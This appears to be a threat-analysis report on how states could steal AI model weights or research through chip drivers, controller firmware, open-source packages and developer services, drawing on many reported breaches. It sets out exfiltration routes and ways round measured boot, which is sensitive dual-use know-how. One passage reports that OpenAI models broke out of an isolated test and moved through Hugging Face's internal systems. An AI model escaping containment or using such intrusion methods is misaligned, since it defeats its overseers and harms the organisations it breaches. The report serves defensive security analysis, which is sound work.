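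Controlling a server doesn't by itself give an attacker the weights. Some controllers can read part of the server's main memory, but a running model's weights are mostly in the AI chips' own memory. An attacker might have to restart the server with altered software to reach them. In a large training run, an unexplained restart interrupts work on many other machines, and engineers will want to know why. An attacker who compromises a chip driver doesn't need that restart, because the driver already handles the weights in normal operation.

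### One firmware maker, many brands

Many server manufacturers adapt their controller firmware from MegaRAC, a package made by American Megatrends (AMI), the company whose firmware NVIDIA's researchers tested. The technology site TechSpot lists Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Huawei, Gigabyte and NVIDIA among the brands that have used AMI's controller firmware. *CVE-2023-25505 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), confirms that NVIDIA's DGX-1, an early server for AI work, used AMI's firmware.

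A single mistake at AMI can therefore appear in competing brands, and in thousands of machines at one data centre, because data centres buy identical machines in bulk. Some of AMI's source code has also leaked. TechSpot reports that criminals took it from Gigabyte in 2021, and that researchers later used it to find two more flaws. A state could have studied the same files.

It is unclear how many frontier labs this reaches, because labs rarely publish which firmware their servers use and several of the largest data-centre operators design their own machines. Google, Meta and Microsoft helped to start OpenBMC, a free alternative to packages like AMI's. A malicious addition to AMI's code could also break or disappear before it reaches a lab's servers. The server manufacturer has to adopt the changed code, adapt it to each circuit board and release its own version, which the data centre then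 has to install.

### The controller flaw that attackers used

In March 2025 the firmware-security company Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC with the maximum severity score of 10. It let anyone who could reach a controller over the network become its administrator without logging in. On 25 June, CISA (2025) added it to the government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Federal agencies had until 16 July to deal with it, according to its NVD entry.

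Eclypsium's *A Historic First* points out that this was the first controller flaw on that list. Eclypsium sells products that check firmware, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but it was the government that listed the flaw. Neither CISA nor Eclypsium named the attackers or any victim. The case shows that someone has attacked controllers, but not that a state did so or that anyone corrupted a release from AMI.

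A lab can block much of this by keeping its controllers on a separate, closely watched management network. Moore's scan found about 84,000 controllers that anyone on the internet could contact, but a frontier lab's controllers should not be among them. However, InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) warns that thousands of servers in a GPU cluster can share one management network, so an attacker who gets in and compromises one controller may have a route to others.

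Individual controller flaws are also becoming easier to find. Moore's project used AI models to examine 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors and produced 123 confirmed findings. If one project can do that, an intelligence agency should have little trouble replacing a flaw that it loses, so it could be less careful with a controller flaw than with a stolen cloud signing key.

Renting servers adds another risk that doesn't involve the supplier. In 2019 Eclypsium demonstrated that a customer who rented a whole server could leave malicious controller firmware on it for the next customer. A lab that takes over machines from a smaller cloud has to trust that the provider cleaned them properly.

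### The Equation Group's disks

The clearest published case of a state using firmware dates from February 2015, when the Russian security company Kaspersky described a hacking group it called the Equation Group. Kaspersky did not name a country, but press reports and many outside researchers have linked the group to the NSA. One of the group's tools could rewrite the firmware of hard disks from more than a dozen brands, including Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba. The altered firmware survived erasing the disk and reinstalling the operating system, and it could keep a hidden storage area on the disk.

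Kaspersky counted about 500 victims of the group worldwide but found the disk tool on only a few of their machines. It concluded that the group probably kept the tool for its most valuable targets or for very unusual circumstances, as one would expect an agency to do with a capability that it can lose.

This case is good evidence that a state will do difficult and expensive work to stay hidden below the operating system, but much weaker evidence that it would start with a firmware supplier. Kaspersky did not find that any disk maker had shipped malicious firmware. The group got into each computer by some other route and then rewrote the disk's firmware. But it probably needed the makers' internal documents or source code to write working firmware for so many brands, so the makers may have been targeted for that information even if they never delivered the attack.

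An implant that researchers found in HPE's server controllers in 2021 was also a way to keep and use access to a server. According to Moore, it survived upgrades by faking their installation and could wipe the server's disks on command. No public evidence connects it with a corrupted HPE release.

### Signatures, slow updates and terabytes

The most obvious of several obstacles to corrupting a vendor's release is that vendors sign their drivers and firmware, and a well-configured machine rejects anything without a valid signature. An attacker must steal the signing key or change the code before the vendor signs it. States have stolen such keys before. Stuxnet included malicious drivers with genuine signatures from Realtek and JMicron, two Taiwanese chip companies, though the attackers delivered the drivers themselves rather than through official updates.

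The next obstacle is that labs update slowly. A new driver can slow or crash a training run, so a careful operator tries it on a few machines and then stays with one version for months. Meanwhile, universities, companies and security researchers install the same release, and any of them might notice something odd. However, slow updating also leaves known flaws open for longer. NVIDIA has published the source code of its Linux kernel driver since 2022, so a lab can inspect that part and build it itself, but the CUDA libraries and the chips' internal firmware remain mostly closed.

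Differences between machines also complicate firmware attacks. Code written for one manufacturer's controller may fail on another's, or on next year's model. The attacker can buy the same equipment to practise on, but must first find out which equipment the lab uses. A driver attack is easier to prepare because one NVIDIA release runs on many kinds of server.

Measured boot, a more technical defence, checks whether a server's startup firmware has been altered. As the server starts, each piece of software records a digital fingerprint of the next in a security chip, and another computer compares the fingerprints with an approved list. If an intruder has altered the firmware on the server, the fingerprints will not match. But the vendor normally supplies the list, so if an attacker changed the release before the vendor signed it, the list will contain the malicious version's fingerprint and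 the server will pass the check.

The attacker must then copy the weights out of the lab. A two-terabyte model takes a little under two days to copy at 100 megabits per second and about six months at 1 megabit per second, by which time the lab may have replaced the model. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit on the connection out of the area that holds the weights, so that even a thief who controls every machine inside cannot send out a copy quickly enough for it to be useful. Such a limit would not stop the theft of something small, such as an encryption key or a research note, or sabotage, which requires no large transfer.

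### Rare, or well hidden?

No state has been publicly proven to have corrupted a major AI-chip vendor's official driver or firmware and sent it to customers. In one of the closest cases, attackers corrupted the official update service of ASUS, but ASUS is a computer maker and the malicious update was not a chip driver. In another, a criminal group called Lapsus$, which included teenagers, broke into NVIDIA in 2022 and stole internal files, including two expired signing certificates that other criminals used to make malware look like NVIDIA software. The group is not known to have altered a release, but its success suggests that a state agency could probably break in too.

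The best-known accusation in this area is unproven. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that Chinese agents had added spy chips to Supermicro server boards. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon all denied it, and no one has publicly produced such a board.

States may have had easier options. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked show NSA staff opening shipments of network equipment and installing implants before the customer received them. This method alters only the chosen target's hardware. An agency that can do this, or buy an ordinary software flaw, has less reason to risk an operation inside a chip company.

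A state can also conceal that it has compromised a supplier. RAND describes how the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines under its own name to dozens of governments, and used it to read other countries' messages for decades. Crypto AG was a small company in a secretive trade, though, and it would be harder to hide a change in a product like NVIDIA's driver from thousands of engineers.

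The lack of known cases is probably stronger evidence that states haven't corrupted drivers than that they haven't corrupted firmware, because more people examine drivers. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of some state having corrupted a release over the past decade started at 20 per cent for each, and that the public would have learned of it by now in 70 per cent of driver cases but only 20 per cent of firmware cases. Hearing nothing then lowers the chance to about 7 per cent for drivers, but only to about 17 per cent for firmware. The lack of known cases is therefore a fairly good argument against ranking drivers first, but a weak argument for ranking firmware either higher or lower.

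### Rating drivers and firmware

These ratings assume that a state corrupts an official release. A state that only exploits a flaw needs a foothold first but risks much less.

| Measure | NVIDIA's drivers | Controller firmware from a shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | High | Moderate, and uncertain |
| Privilege | Very high | High |
| Detection risk | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Burned capability | Very high | High |

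One of the four labs that use NVIDIA does only about a tenth of its computing on NVIDIA chips, but NVIDIA's reach is still high because one group of machines can hold a complete model. A shared firmware supplier could in principle have the same reach, but its rating is lower because big data-centre operators often use their own designs and AMI's code passes through other companies before it reaches a server.

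Drivers get the higher rating for privilege because they handle the weights directly and work inside the area that confidential computing protects. Corrupted controller firmware can take over the server and survive a reinstallation, but it usually needs another step to reach a running model. Firmware rates better for avoiding detection because few organisations examine it at all, whereas a corrupted driver would go to a very large number of customers, some of whom test it closely. Neither rating covers the transfer of the weights, which a lab can watch for whichever component the attacker uses.

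The burn rating for drivers reflects how much else a state could do from inside NVIDIA, whose software runs in foreign research centres and companies as well as AI labs. Access to a firmware supplier would be valuable for similar reasons, but losing it would matter less because the state could use other firmware flaws instead. NVIDIA's drivers look like the better target for stealing weights, provided the state can get its code into a release at all. Firmware looks better for an agency that already has access to its target and wants to keep it for years. Attackers have also used firmware this way in the published cases.

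## The case for open-source packages

Corrupting an NVIDIA release requires getting into a large company with its own security team, while corrupting an open-source package may only require deceiving one volunteer. Nearly every lab installs such packages, and an attacker who is discovered often loses little more than a stolen account and some malware. A state could start with these packages simply because an attempt takes little effort and risks little.

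Programmers download most packages from public registries. Two of the largest are npm, which holds packages for JavaScript, the language of websites and many desktop apps, and PyPI, which holds packages for Python, the main language of AI research. *Hidden Amplifiers* (Podder, Gonzalez Arellano and Ray, 2026) reports more than 4 million packages on npm and more than 763,000 on PyPI. An installer fetches the package a programmer asks for and all the packages it depends on, directly or indirectly. Unless the programmer has fixed the versions, the installer usually takes the newest ones, and some of the code may run as soon as it arrives. Anyone who can publish a new version of a popular package can therefore run code on many strangers' computers within minutes.

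### Large frameworks and the packages beneath them

PyTorch would be a hard first target. It started at Meta, a foundation now runs it, and paid engineers from several companies review changes. Google DeepMind mostly uses JAX, a similar toolkit that Google's own staff maintain. Inserting malicious code into either would involve many of the same problems as corrupting a driver.

But these frameworks also install smaller packages that other people maintain. In December 2022, attackers bypassed PyTorch's reviewers and reached its users by uploading a package to PyPI under the name of one of PyTorch's components.

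Podder and colleagues examined 50 packages from npm and PyPI and found 12 that had fewer than 50 functions but more than 50,000 dependents, meaning packages that need them directly or through a chain of other packages. One of them, inherits, has 23 lines of code and about 1.19 million dependents. Another, utils-merge, has eight lines and about 227,000 dependents.

Their sample leaned towards popular packages, so it can't show how common such cases are. The dependents are packages rather than companies. All seven of the examples they list are written in JavaScript, so a malicious version would be more likely to reach a lab's websites and laptops than the machines that train its models.

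Podder and colleagues also score each function by multiplying a measure of how complicated and central its code is by the logarithm of the package's dependents. The score for inherits is about 12, while a function in a larger package with about a twentieth as many dependents scores 40. The lower score for inherits makes sense for accidental flaws, since 23 lines leave little room for a mistake. But it probably understates the danger from an attacker who has taken over the maintainer's account and can replace those lines with anything. However, a finished package rarely needs an update, so a new version might attract attention.

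### Less planning, earlier discovery

Vanderlee and Carrera (2026), who work in threat intelligence at Google, judge in *Batten Down Your Packages* that package attacks offer the same efficiency, scale and initial stealth as tampering with a commercial vendor's code or updates, but "typically require significantly less planning and resources". They add that defenders often find and publicise malicious packages much sooner. They give no figures for the effort, so this is an expert judgement, though it comes from people who have investigated both kinds of attack.

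Vanderlee and Carrera also report that tampering with vendors remains rare, while the number of malicious packages that defenders identified rose by 1,444 per cent from 2024 to 2025. Better searching may explain some of that rise, and the count presumably includes many packages that hardly anyone installed, but attackers clearly find this route worth trying.

### A North Korean group's packages

The best evidence that a state favors attacking through open-source packages comes from North Korea. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* links a series of attacks on npm packages to one group, which Microsoft calls Sapphire Sleet.

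In March 2025 the group put a malicious file into a package called typo-crypto. Few people downloaded it, and Amazon's analysts think it was probably a trial run. In September the group took over debug and chalk, two very popular packages that programmers use to print diagnostic messages and colour text. The security company Wiz found that this attack affected roughly one in ten cloud environments within two hours. In March 2026 the group compromised axios, which fetches data over the web and has more than 100 million downloads a week.

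AWS attributes the whole series to the group with medium confidence, based on shared techniques, reused code and the servers that controlled the malware. The attribution is firmer for the axios attack, because Google and Microsoft also attribute it to North Korean hackers.

For debug, chalk and axios, the group got in by deceiving a maintainer. The attackers approached axios's lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, posing as the founder of a well-known company. By his account, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), they invited him to a convincing Slack workspace with channels where they shared LinkedIn posts. They then arranged a video call, during which a fake error message appeared. Saayman had two-factor sign-in on his account, according to Slashdot's *Top NPM Maintainers Targeted with AI Deepfakes in Massive Supply-Chain Attack*, but the attackers persuaded him to install malware on his own computer.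 Taking over one person's account this way requires a lot of work, but far less than an operation inside a chip company would.

The npm registry removed the malicious versions of axios within three hours, but Google still helped affected customers in at least 15 industries and 13 countries. Slashdot also reports Wiz's estimates that axios is in about 80 per cent of cloud and code environments, and that the malicious versions were in about 3 per cent of those it had scanned. If the two figures are comparable, the attack reached only about one in 27 of the environments that use axios. A short-lived malicious version would therefore reach far fewer labs than the package's popularity suggests.

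The group soon resumed its attacks after being publicly exposed. In June 2026 it took over the account of one maintainer of Mastra, a free toolkit for building AI agents, and published malicious versions of more than 140 packages. Microsoft (2026) attributes this attack to Sapphire Sleet with high confidence. Microsoft noticed that someone had published the new version by hand, whereas the project's automated system had published earlier ones. The malware sent the attackers information about each computer it infected, and on some high-value machines they then installed a second backdoor and took direct control.

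### Inside OpenAI, twice in two months

The axios attack also reached a frontier lab. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports that on 31 March, an automated job for signing its Mac apps downloaded and ran the malicious version. The job had access to the certificate that proves an app comes from OpenAI. An attacker with that certificate could have made malware look like ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks the malware probably failed to copy the certificate, partly because of the order in which the job ran its steps, but replaced the certificate anyway.

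The group published a malicious version of a package that much of the software industry uses. One of OpenAI's build jobs, which had no waiting period for new packages, installed it. Nothing public suggests that the group was targeting OpenAI.

Six weeks later OpenAI disclosed another case, which began with TanStack, a family of packages for building web applications. Sharma's *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence* reports that the attackers used the project's own release system to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware reached two employees' devices. The attackers then got into some of the internal code repositories those employees could open and took a limited amount of "credential material", such as passwords and keys. OpenAI replaced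 the certificates for signing its apps, which were also in those repositories.

OpenAI brought in an outside forensics firm and found no evidence that the attackers had taken user data or intellectual property, or altered its software. After the axios attack, the company had begun introducing settings that make a computer wait before installing a newly published package, but the two devices did not have them yet.

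This case is more worrying than axios if the attacker is a state that wants research. The malware collected credentials, as it was designed to do, but an attacker with other interests could have used the same access to look for training code or notes on unreleased methods. Model weights would have been harder to reach, because the machines that hold them are well separated from employees' devices.

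Stolen credentials can also stay useful long after a registry removes the malicious package. The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026) reports that someone used a token linked to the TanStack attack to copy about 170 private repositories from the security company CrowdSec. The token belonged to a former employee's account.

### LiteLLM's review process

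LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program call models from many AI companies through one interface. The machines that run it often hold keys to several AI services, so the package is an obvious target. Attackers published malicious versions twice in 2026.

The first attack, in March, may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations (Ofonagoro, 2026, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*).

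The October attack is better evidence about the value of review, because LiteLLM is a company with a director of security and rules for approving releases. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a key that LiteLLM had accidentally published in May. Staff removed the file containing the key and marked the key for cancellation, but never cancelled it. On 10 October the attacker used the key to get a token with full control over the company's code.

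The attacker first tried to change the release process through an ordinary proposal but could not get it approved, so they used the stolen token to switch off the restriction, which left more obvious traces. Publishing a release normally also required approval from an account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed that rule the same week to release updates faster. Wang acknowledges that an attacker with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway.

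Nobody reported the break-in while the attacker was only inside the company's systems. The attacker published the malicious version on 21 October, eleven days after the break-in, and an outside researcher reported it within half an hour, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). The attacker might have stayed hidden for much longer by reading LiteLLM's private code and publishing nothing, but would then have reached only LiteLLM.

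The malicious version of LiteLLM was downloaded about 49,000 times in about two hours on PyPI, according to Wiz figures reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so the number of victims was probably much smaller. The malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even for programs that never used LiteLLM. No affected organisation has publicly confirmed a breach, and it is unclear whether any frontier lab installed that version.

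### Which attackers were criminals

Security companies and police blame a criminal group called TeamPCP for the March attack on LiteLLM and the attack on TanStack. In August 2026 Australian police charged two alleged members, both men in their early twenties (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). Investigators estimate that the group's whole campaign compromised more than 1,000 organisations and exposed more than 500,000 credentials. This is hard to reconcile with the figure of 2,500 organisations for LiteLLM alone, unless that figure includes many whose credentials were at risk but never misused.

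| Date | Package | Attacker | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | typo-crypto | North Korean group (medium confidence) | Few downloads |
| September 2025 | debug, chalk | North Korean group (medium confidence) | About one in ten cloud environments |
| March 2026 | LiteLLM | TeamPCP, criminal | Credentials from perhaps 2,500 organisations |
| March 2026 | axios | North Korean group | One OpenAI build job, among many victims |
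| May 2026 | TanStack | TeamPCP, criminal | Two OpenAI employees' devices, among others |
| June 2026 | Mastra | North Korean group (high confidence) | More than 140 malicious packages |
| October 2026 | LiteLLM | Unknown | About 49,000 downloads |

The unknown attacker in October behaved like a criminal. Within about four and a half hours of publication, someone was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Wiz recognised this as a common fraud, in which criminals run AI services on a victim's account and leave the victim with the bill. A state could imitate that behaviour as cover, but there is no sign that one did.

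If a small criminal group can get into OpenAI's code repositories, apparently without targeting the company specifically, cost will not deter an intelligence agency. The agency might not need to carry out the attack itself. Vanderlee and Carrera report that TeamPCP made money by selling stolen data directly or by working with extortion groups. A state could buy a lab's credentials through an intermediary, and the lab would see what looked like ordinary criminal theft. No public evidence shows that a state has obtained a frontier lab's credentials this way.

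### Cheap enough to repeat

A single package attack is unlikely to get a state what it wants from a lab. The registry may remove the bad version before the lab installs it, or the malware may end up on an unimportant machine. But if being discovered does the state almost no harm, it can keep trying.

Suppose one attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success against any of the labs. If the attempts are independent, 20 of them give about a 33 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98²⁰). A stolen cloud signing key offers much better odds on the first try, but the attacker might never get a second try.

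The attempts would not be independent, because defenders learn from each one. OpenAI started delaying new packages after malicious versions of axios were published. Vanderlee and Carrera recommend waiting at least 24 hours before using new npm packages, which would have been long enough to avoid those versions. In July 2026 Dependabot, a widely used tool that proposes updates, introduced a three-day wait by default. The same month, npm stopped running packages' installation scripts automatically. Waiting works even if every customer does it, because security companies scan new packages as they appear.

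These defences should lower the odds considerably for a lab that applies them everywhere. But a lab sometimes needs an urgent security fix before the waiting period ends, and a delay of a few days does little against two other methods. AWS describes attackers who publish a useful package, maintain it properly for weeks or months, and then make it malicious. Others keep the harmful part on an outside server, where a scan of the package won't find it.

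### The patient version

The best-known attempt to earn trust before attacking was aimed at xz utils, a set of free file-compression tools included in many Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing in 2021, gradually took over much of the work from the project's tired volunteer maintainer, and added a hidden backdoor in early 2024. The backdoor could have given the attacker control of servers that accept remote logins.

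In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He investigated and found the backdoor before it reached most of the systems it was apparently meant for. The discovery ruined the reputation Jia Tan had built over more than two years. Many researchers suspect a state was responsible because of the patience involved, but no government has publicly named one.

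A trusted identity takes much longer to replace than malware does, so the usual argument that an attacker loses little when a package is caught does not apply here. The identity lets the attacker get code into a product with the maintainer's approval, and a lab that waits a week before updating will still install it. An OC5 operation, with years to work and a large staff, could maintain several such identities at once, so that one discovery would not end the effort.

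### Does a thief's choice predict a spy's?

The record above has an obvious weakness as evidence about AI labs because the North Korean group wanted money. AWS regards the group's campaigns as financially motivated. Microsoft describes stealing cryptocurrency as the group's main purpose, and the Mastra malware checked browsers for 166 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

Breadth and speed make open-source packages very useful for stealing cryptocurrency, but much less useful to a state that wants model weights. A cryptocurrency thief benefits from every extra victim and can finish within hours. The state is interested in perhaps five companies, and any of the thousands of other organisations that install the package might notice the attack. The state also needs time to find and copy the weights.

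This is a good reason not to treat the North Korean attacks as a forecast, but it doesn't make the route any harder, and a state could adapt the method. The Mastra attackers already infected many machines and then chose some for closer attention. A state that wanted AI research could do the same and keep only the infections inside AI companies. It would still have to accept public discovery within hours or days, after which every lab would search its machines for the malware.

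### How packages rate

Open-source packages have very high reach because all the labs build software from them, even though the labs differ in their clouds and chips. Any one attack has lower reach, because it only affects labs that install the malicious version before someone removes it.

The privilege an attacker gains from a package depends on where it runs, and is moderate on average. On an employee's laptop, the package may be able to read source code, messages and passwords. A package that the training program itself loads is much more dangerous, because it runs alongside the weights and can read them without special permission. The attacks known to have reached OpenAI affected employees' devices and a build job. The attack on the build job probably didn't obtain the certificate it could have accessed.

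A hijacked popular package carries a high risk of detection because thousands of people install it and several security companies scan it. The risk is lower for a backdoor added by a trusted maintainer, although a single curious engineer found the one in xz utils.

Burned capability is low in the first case. The North Korean group lost its access to axios in March and was attacking Mastra by June. Burned capability is high in the second case, because the attacker loses an identity that took years to build.

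On these ratings, packages look like the best class so far for gaining a first foothold, and a reasonable choice for stealing code or research notes. They look worse for stealing weights, unless the state can get a package into the training software and keep it there. A lab that delays installing new releases on every machine makes the easier method much less useful and pushes the attacker towards the slower one, which takes more resources.

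## The case for developer services

Malware that reached two OpenAI employees' devices in May 2026 gave the attackers access to internal code repositories. An attacker who broke into the services where a lab's staff store code, chat, write documents and record meetings would not need to compromise employees' devices. A state that wants research ideas could start with these services because they contain those ideas.

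An idea also tends to exist in several places. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a training recipe that a lab keeps in code, internal documentation and its developers' heads. A thief needs only one copy, so the recipe is only as safe as the least protected service that holds it. The researchers also found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how hard it is to steal.

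Developer services vary a lot in what they would give an attacker.

| Kind of service | What it holds | What an attacker could change |
|---|---|---|
| Code hosting and automated builds | Source code, and keys that build jobs use | The software that the lab runs or releases |
| Sign-in and device management | Staff accounts and their permissions | Who can log in, and sometimes what runs on laptops |
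| Chat, documents and meeting notes | Research discussion, plans, passwords that people paste | Little beyond the messages and files |
| Analytics and sales tools | Customers' contact details and records of use | Very little |

### How one service acts inside another

Suppose a researcher wants a note-taking app to summarise her team's chat. She clicks a button to connect the app to the chat service, which prompts her to sign in and shows her what the app would be allowed to do, such as read certain channels. If she approves, the chat service gives the app a permission token, a long string of characters that stands for her approval. The app sends the token with every later request, and the chat service checks that the token is still valid and covers that request. Most large services use a standard called OAuth for this.

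The app never learns her password, and she can cancel its access without changing anything else. This is better than handing out passwords, but most permission tokens work for anyone who holds them. The chat service checked her password and second factor when she approved the app, but it does not check them again when the app reads her messages. Many tokens expire within hours, but the app usually also has a longer-lasting one that it can exchange for replacements. An administrator can approve an app for the whole company, and the approval may stay active after everyone has stopped using the app.

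A small note-taking company might hold access tokens for the chat systems of thousands of customers. An attacker who steals the tokens can read those customers' messages without breaking into the chat service or the customers' own networks.

In a very similar case in August 2025, attackers stole permission tokens from Drift, a sales chatbot owned by the software company Salesloft, and used them to copy data from more than 700 organisations' accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records. They had first broken into Salesloft's GitHub account, and from there they reached the cloud systems where Drift kept the tokens. They did not need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce's own systems. No government has publicly blamed a state for the attack.

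The chain of break-ins can be longer. In 2026 the web-hosting company Vercel traced a theft of customer data to a break-in at the maker of an AI tool, and that break-in began with malware disguised as cheats for the game Roblox.

### A sign-in provider and a handful of victims

The clearest case of a state attacking a service of this kind is the 2023 intrusion at JumpCloud, an American company whose customers use it to manage staff logins and devices. *[Security Update] Incident Details* (Phan, 2023), by JumpCloud's security chief, reports that North Korean hackers got in on 22 June with a phishing message aimed at particular people. JumpCloud noticed odd activity on an internal system five days later. It replaced credentials and rebuilt some of its infrastructure, but saw no sign that the attackers had affected any customers.

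On 5 July JumpCloud found that attackers had misused the feature that lets administrators run commands on their employees' machines. Within 20 hours it began replacing every customer's administrator keys.

The JumpCloud attack affected fewer than ten devices and fewer than five of the more than 200,000 organisations that relied on the company. That total makes the attack look more selective than it was, since many of those organisations used a free version. Computing's *JumpCloud* gives a slightly lower total of 180,000, of which just over 5,000 were paying customers. Even if all the victims were paying customers, the attackers used their access on fewer than one in a thousand of them.

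Outside investigators linked the JumpCloud intrusion to a North Korean unit that steals cryptocurrency, so the motive was the same as in the axios attack. But the axios attackers published a malicious version for anyone to install, whereas the JumpCloud attackers chose their victims from a customer list. A state interested in five AI labs would also want to choose its victims, though it would probably need a different provider, because JumpCloud sells mostly to small and medium-sized companies.

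### Silk Typhoon's change of method

Microsoft (2025) described a similar shift by Silk Typhoon, which has one of the widest ranges of targets of any Chinese state espionage group. Since late 2024, the group had stolen keys and credentials from companies that manage privileged accounts, provide cloud applications or look after cloud data, and used them to break into the systems of those companies' customers. Most of the known victims were in state and local government and the IT industry. The group looked for material on American government policy, law-enforcement investigations and subjects of interest to China.

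Silk Typhoon also abused the kind of permissions that the note-taking app had. In some cases it took over an application that the victim had already approved, so an administrator checking the list of approved applications would have seen a familiar name. The group added its own password to the application and used it to collect email. Some of these applications served several organisations, which could have let the group move from one to another.

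In December 2024, Chinese state hackers used a key stolen from BeyondTrust, a company that provides remote technical support, to get into US Treasury staff computers and read unclassified documents. Press reports later identified the hackers as the group Silk Typhoon.

Microsoft added that it had not seen Silk Typhoon attack its own cloud services directly. Taken at face value, this supports ranking developer services above cloud control planes, because a capable group with a long record of using zero-days chose to attack the suppliers around the cloud instead. But Microsoft also failed to notice Storm-0558 in its own mail service until the State Department called, so the lack of observed attacks is fairly weak evidence that there were none. Most of Silk Typhoon's targets were also organizations where the group would have wanted email or documents, so its choices are a poor guide to how it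 would go after model weights.

At least one Chinese state group wants AI research. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* summarises a September 2026 Google report on how attackers use and target AI. One of the report's examples is this group, UNC6508, which has targeted unpublished AI work at academic, medical and military research institutions in North America. This is some evidence for the motive this section assumes, but these institutions are not frontier labs, and the article doesn't link the group to any particular class of supplier.

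### Mixpanel and Hugging Face

Several AI companies have had break-ins through or at such services, and the damage has varied enormously.

In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had copied data from Mixpanel, a company that measures how people use websites. The data covered some of OpenAI's customers who used its site for developers, and included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers. The attacker did not get chats, passwords, payment details or the keys that customers use to run OpenAI's models, because Mixpanel never had them. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel.

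The stolen list would help someone write convincing phishing messages to OpenAI's customers, but a state would learn almost nothing from it about how OpenAI trains models. The timing is more worrying, because for about two weeks OpenAI could not have known exactly what it had lost. Mixpanel discovered the intrusion around 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected data on the 25th.

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers publish and download AI models and datasets, went deeper. The company's own account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), describes an AI agent that found two ways in and then moved between internal systems. Hugging Face cancelled the compromised keys and began checking whether data had leaked, according to *ИИ-агент атаковал Hugging Face* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on a Russian technology site.

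That article blamed hackers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts that, on the day the article appeared, OpenAI disclosed that the intruders were several of its own models, which had broken out of an isolated test. The case shows that an intruder without a state's patience or stock of stolen access could reach the working systems of a service that much of the AI industry uses, but it is not evidence of what states prefer. It is less clear what a state would gain there. Frontier labs publish some models on Hugging Face and download datasets from it, but they have little reason to keep their most valuable weights there.

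### Cathedral at Anthropic

The incident closest to the argument for developer services took place in October 2026, when AI agents run by Cathedral, a security start-up, found a way into Anthropic through flaws in third-party business software. Cathedral was working under a programme in which Anthropic invites outsiders to test its systems. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that four former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had founded Cathedral only months before. Neither Cathedral nor Anthropic has named the software vendors.

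According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents could read material including meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had reached a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including business contacts and basic account records. It says they did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with its model Claude.

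凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral first spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. If that is right, the whole effort took longer than the 12 hours in the headline. It also strengthens the case for developer services, because the same attackers failed against the lab's own code and succeeded through a supplier's.

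Anthropic says the start-up Cathedral exaggerated what its findings mean for national security, broke some of the programme's rules and did not disclose everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Neither is a neutral judge, because Cathedral sells security tools, including to the government, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, read the draft at the Washington Post's request. He thought the problems were significant and that Anthropic could have managed its vendors better. He also called the risk from connected outside applications a huge problem for everyone, according to Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026).

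Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, quotes an unnamed Trump official who reasoned that if a new start-up could do this, China might not be far behind. That seems a fair inference about how difficult the attack was. A state agency would also have taken more care to stay hidden. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off the access the same day, but it is unclear how much the monitoring would have caught without the report.

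The case is limited evidence about shared suppliers for two reasons. The Slack messages concerned advanced models, but no public information shows that they contained a research method worth stealing. The agents also exploited flaws in software that one customer was using. Other companies use the same software, but there is no sign that the agents entered the vendors' systems or another lab's.

### Far from the weights

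Most developer services are a poor place to start for an attacker who wants model weights. Chat and sales systems don't hold weights, and Anthropic's separation between its business systems and its models apparently worked against Cathedral.

Information stolen from a supplier can still help an attacker reach a lab's models. After criminals used the LiteLLM package to break into Mercor, which recruits people to give feedback on AI models, outsiders learned from the stolen data how Anthropic named its files and earlier models. They used those naming patterns to guess where Anthropic had put Claude Mythos, a restricted model, and gained access to it, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. Being able to query the model is valuable, but the outsiders did not get a copy of its weights.

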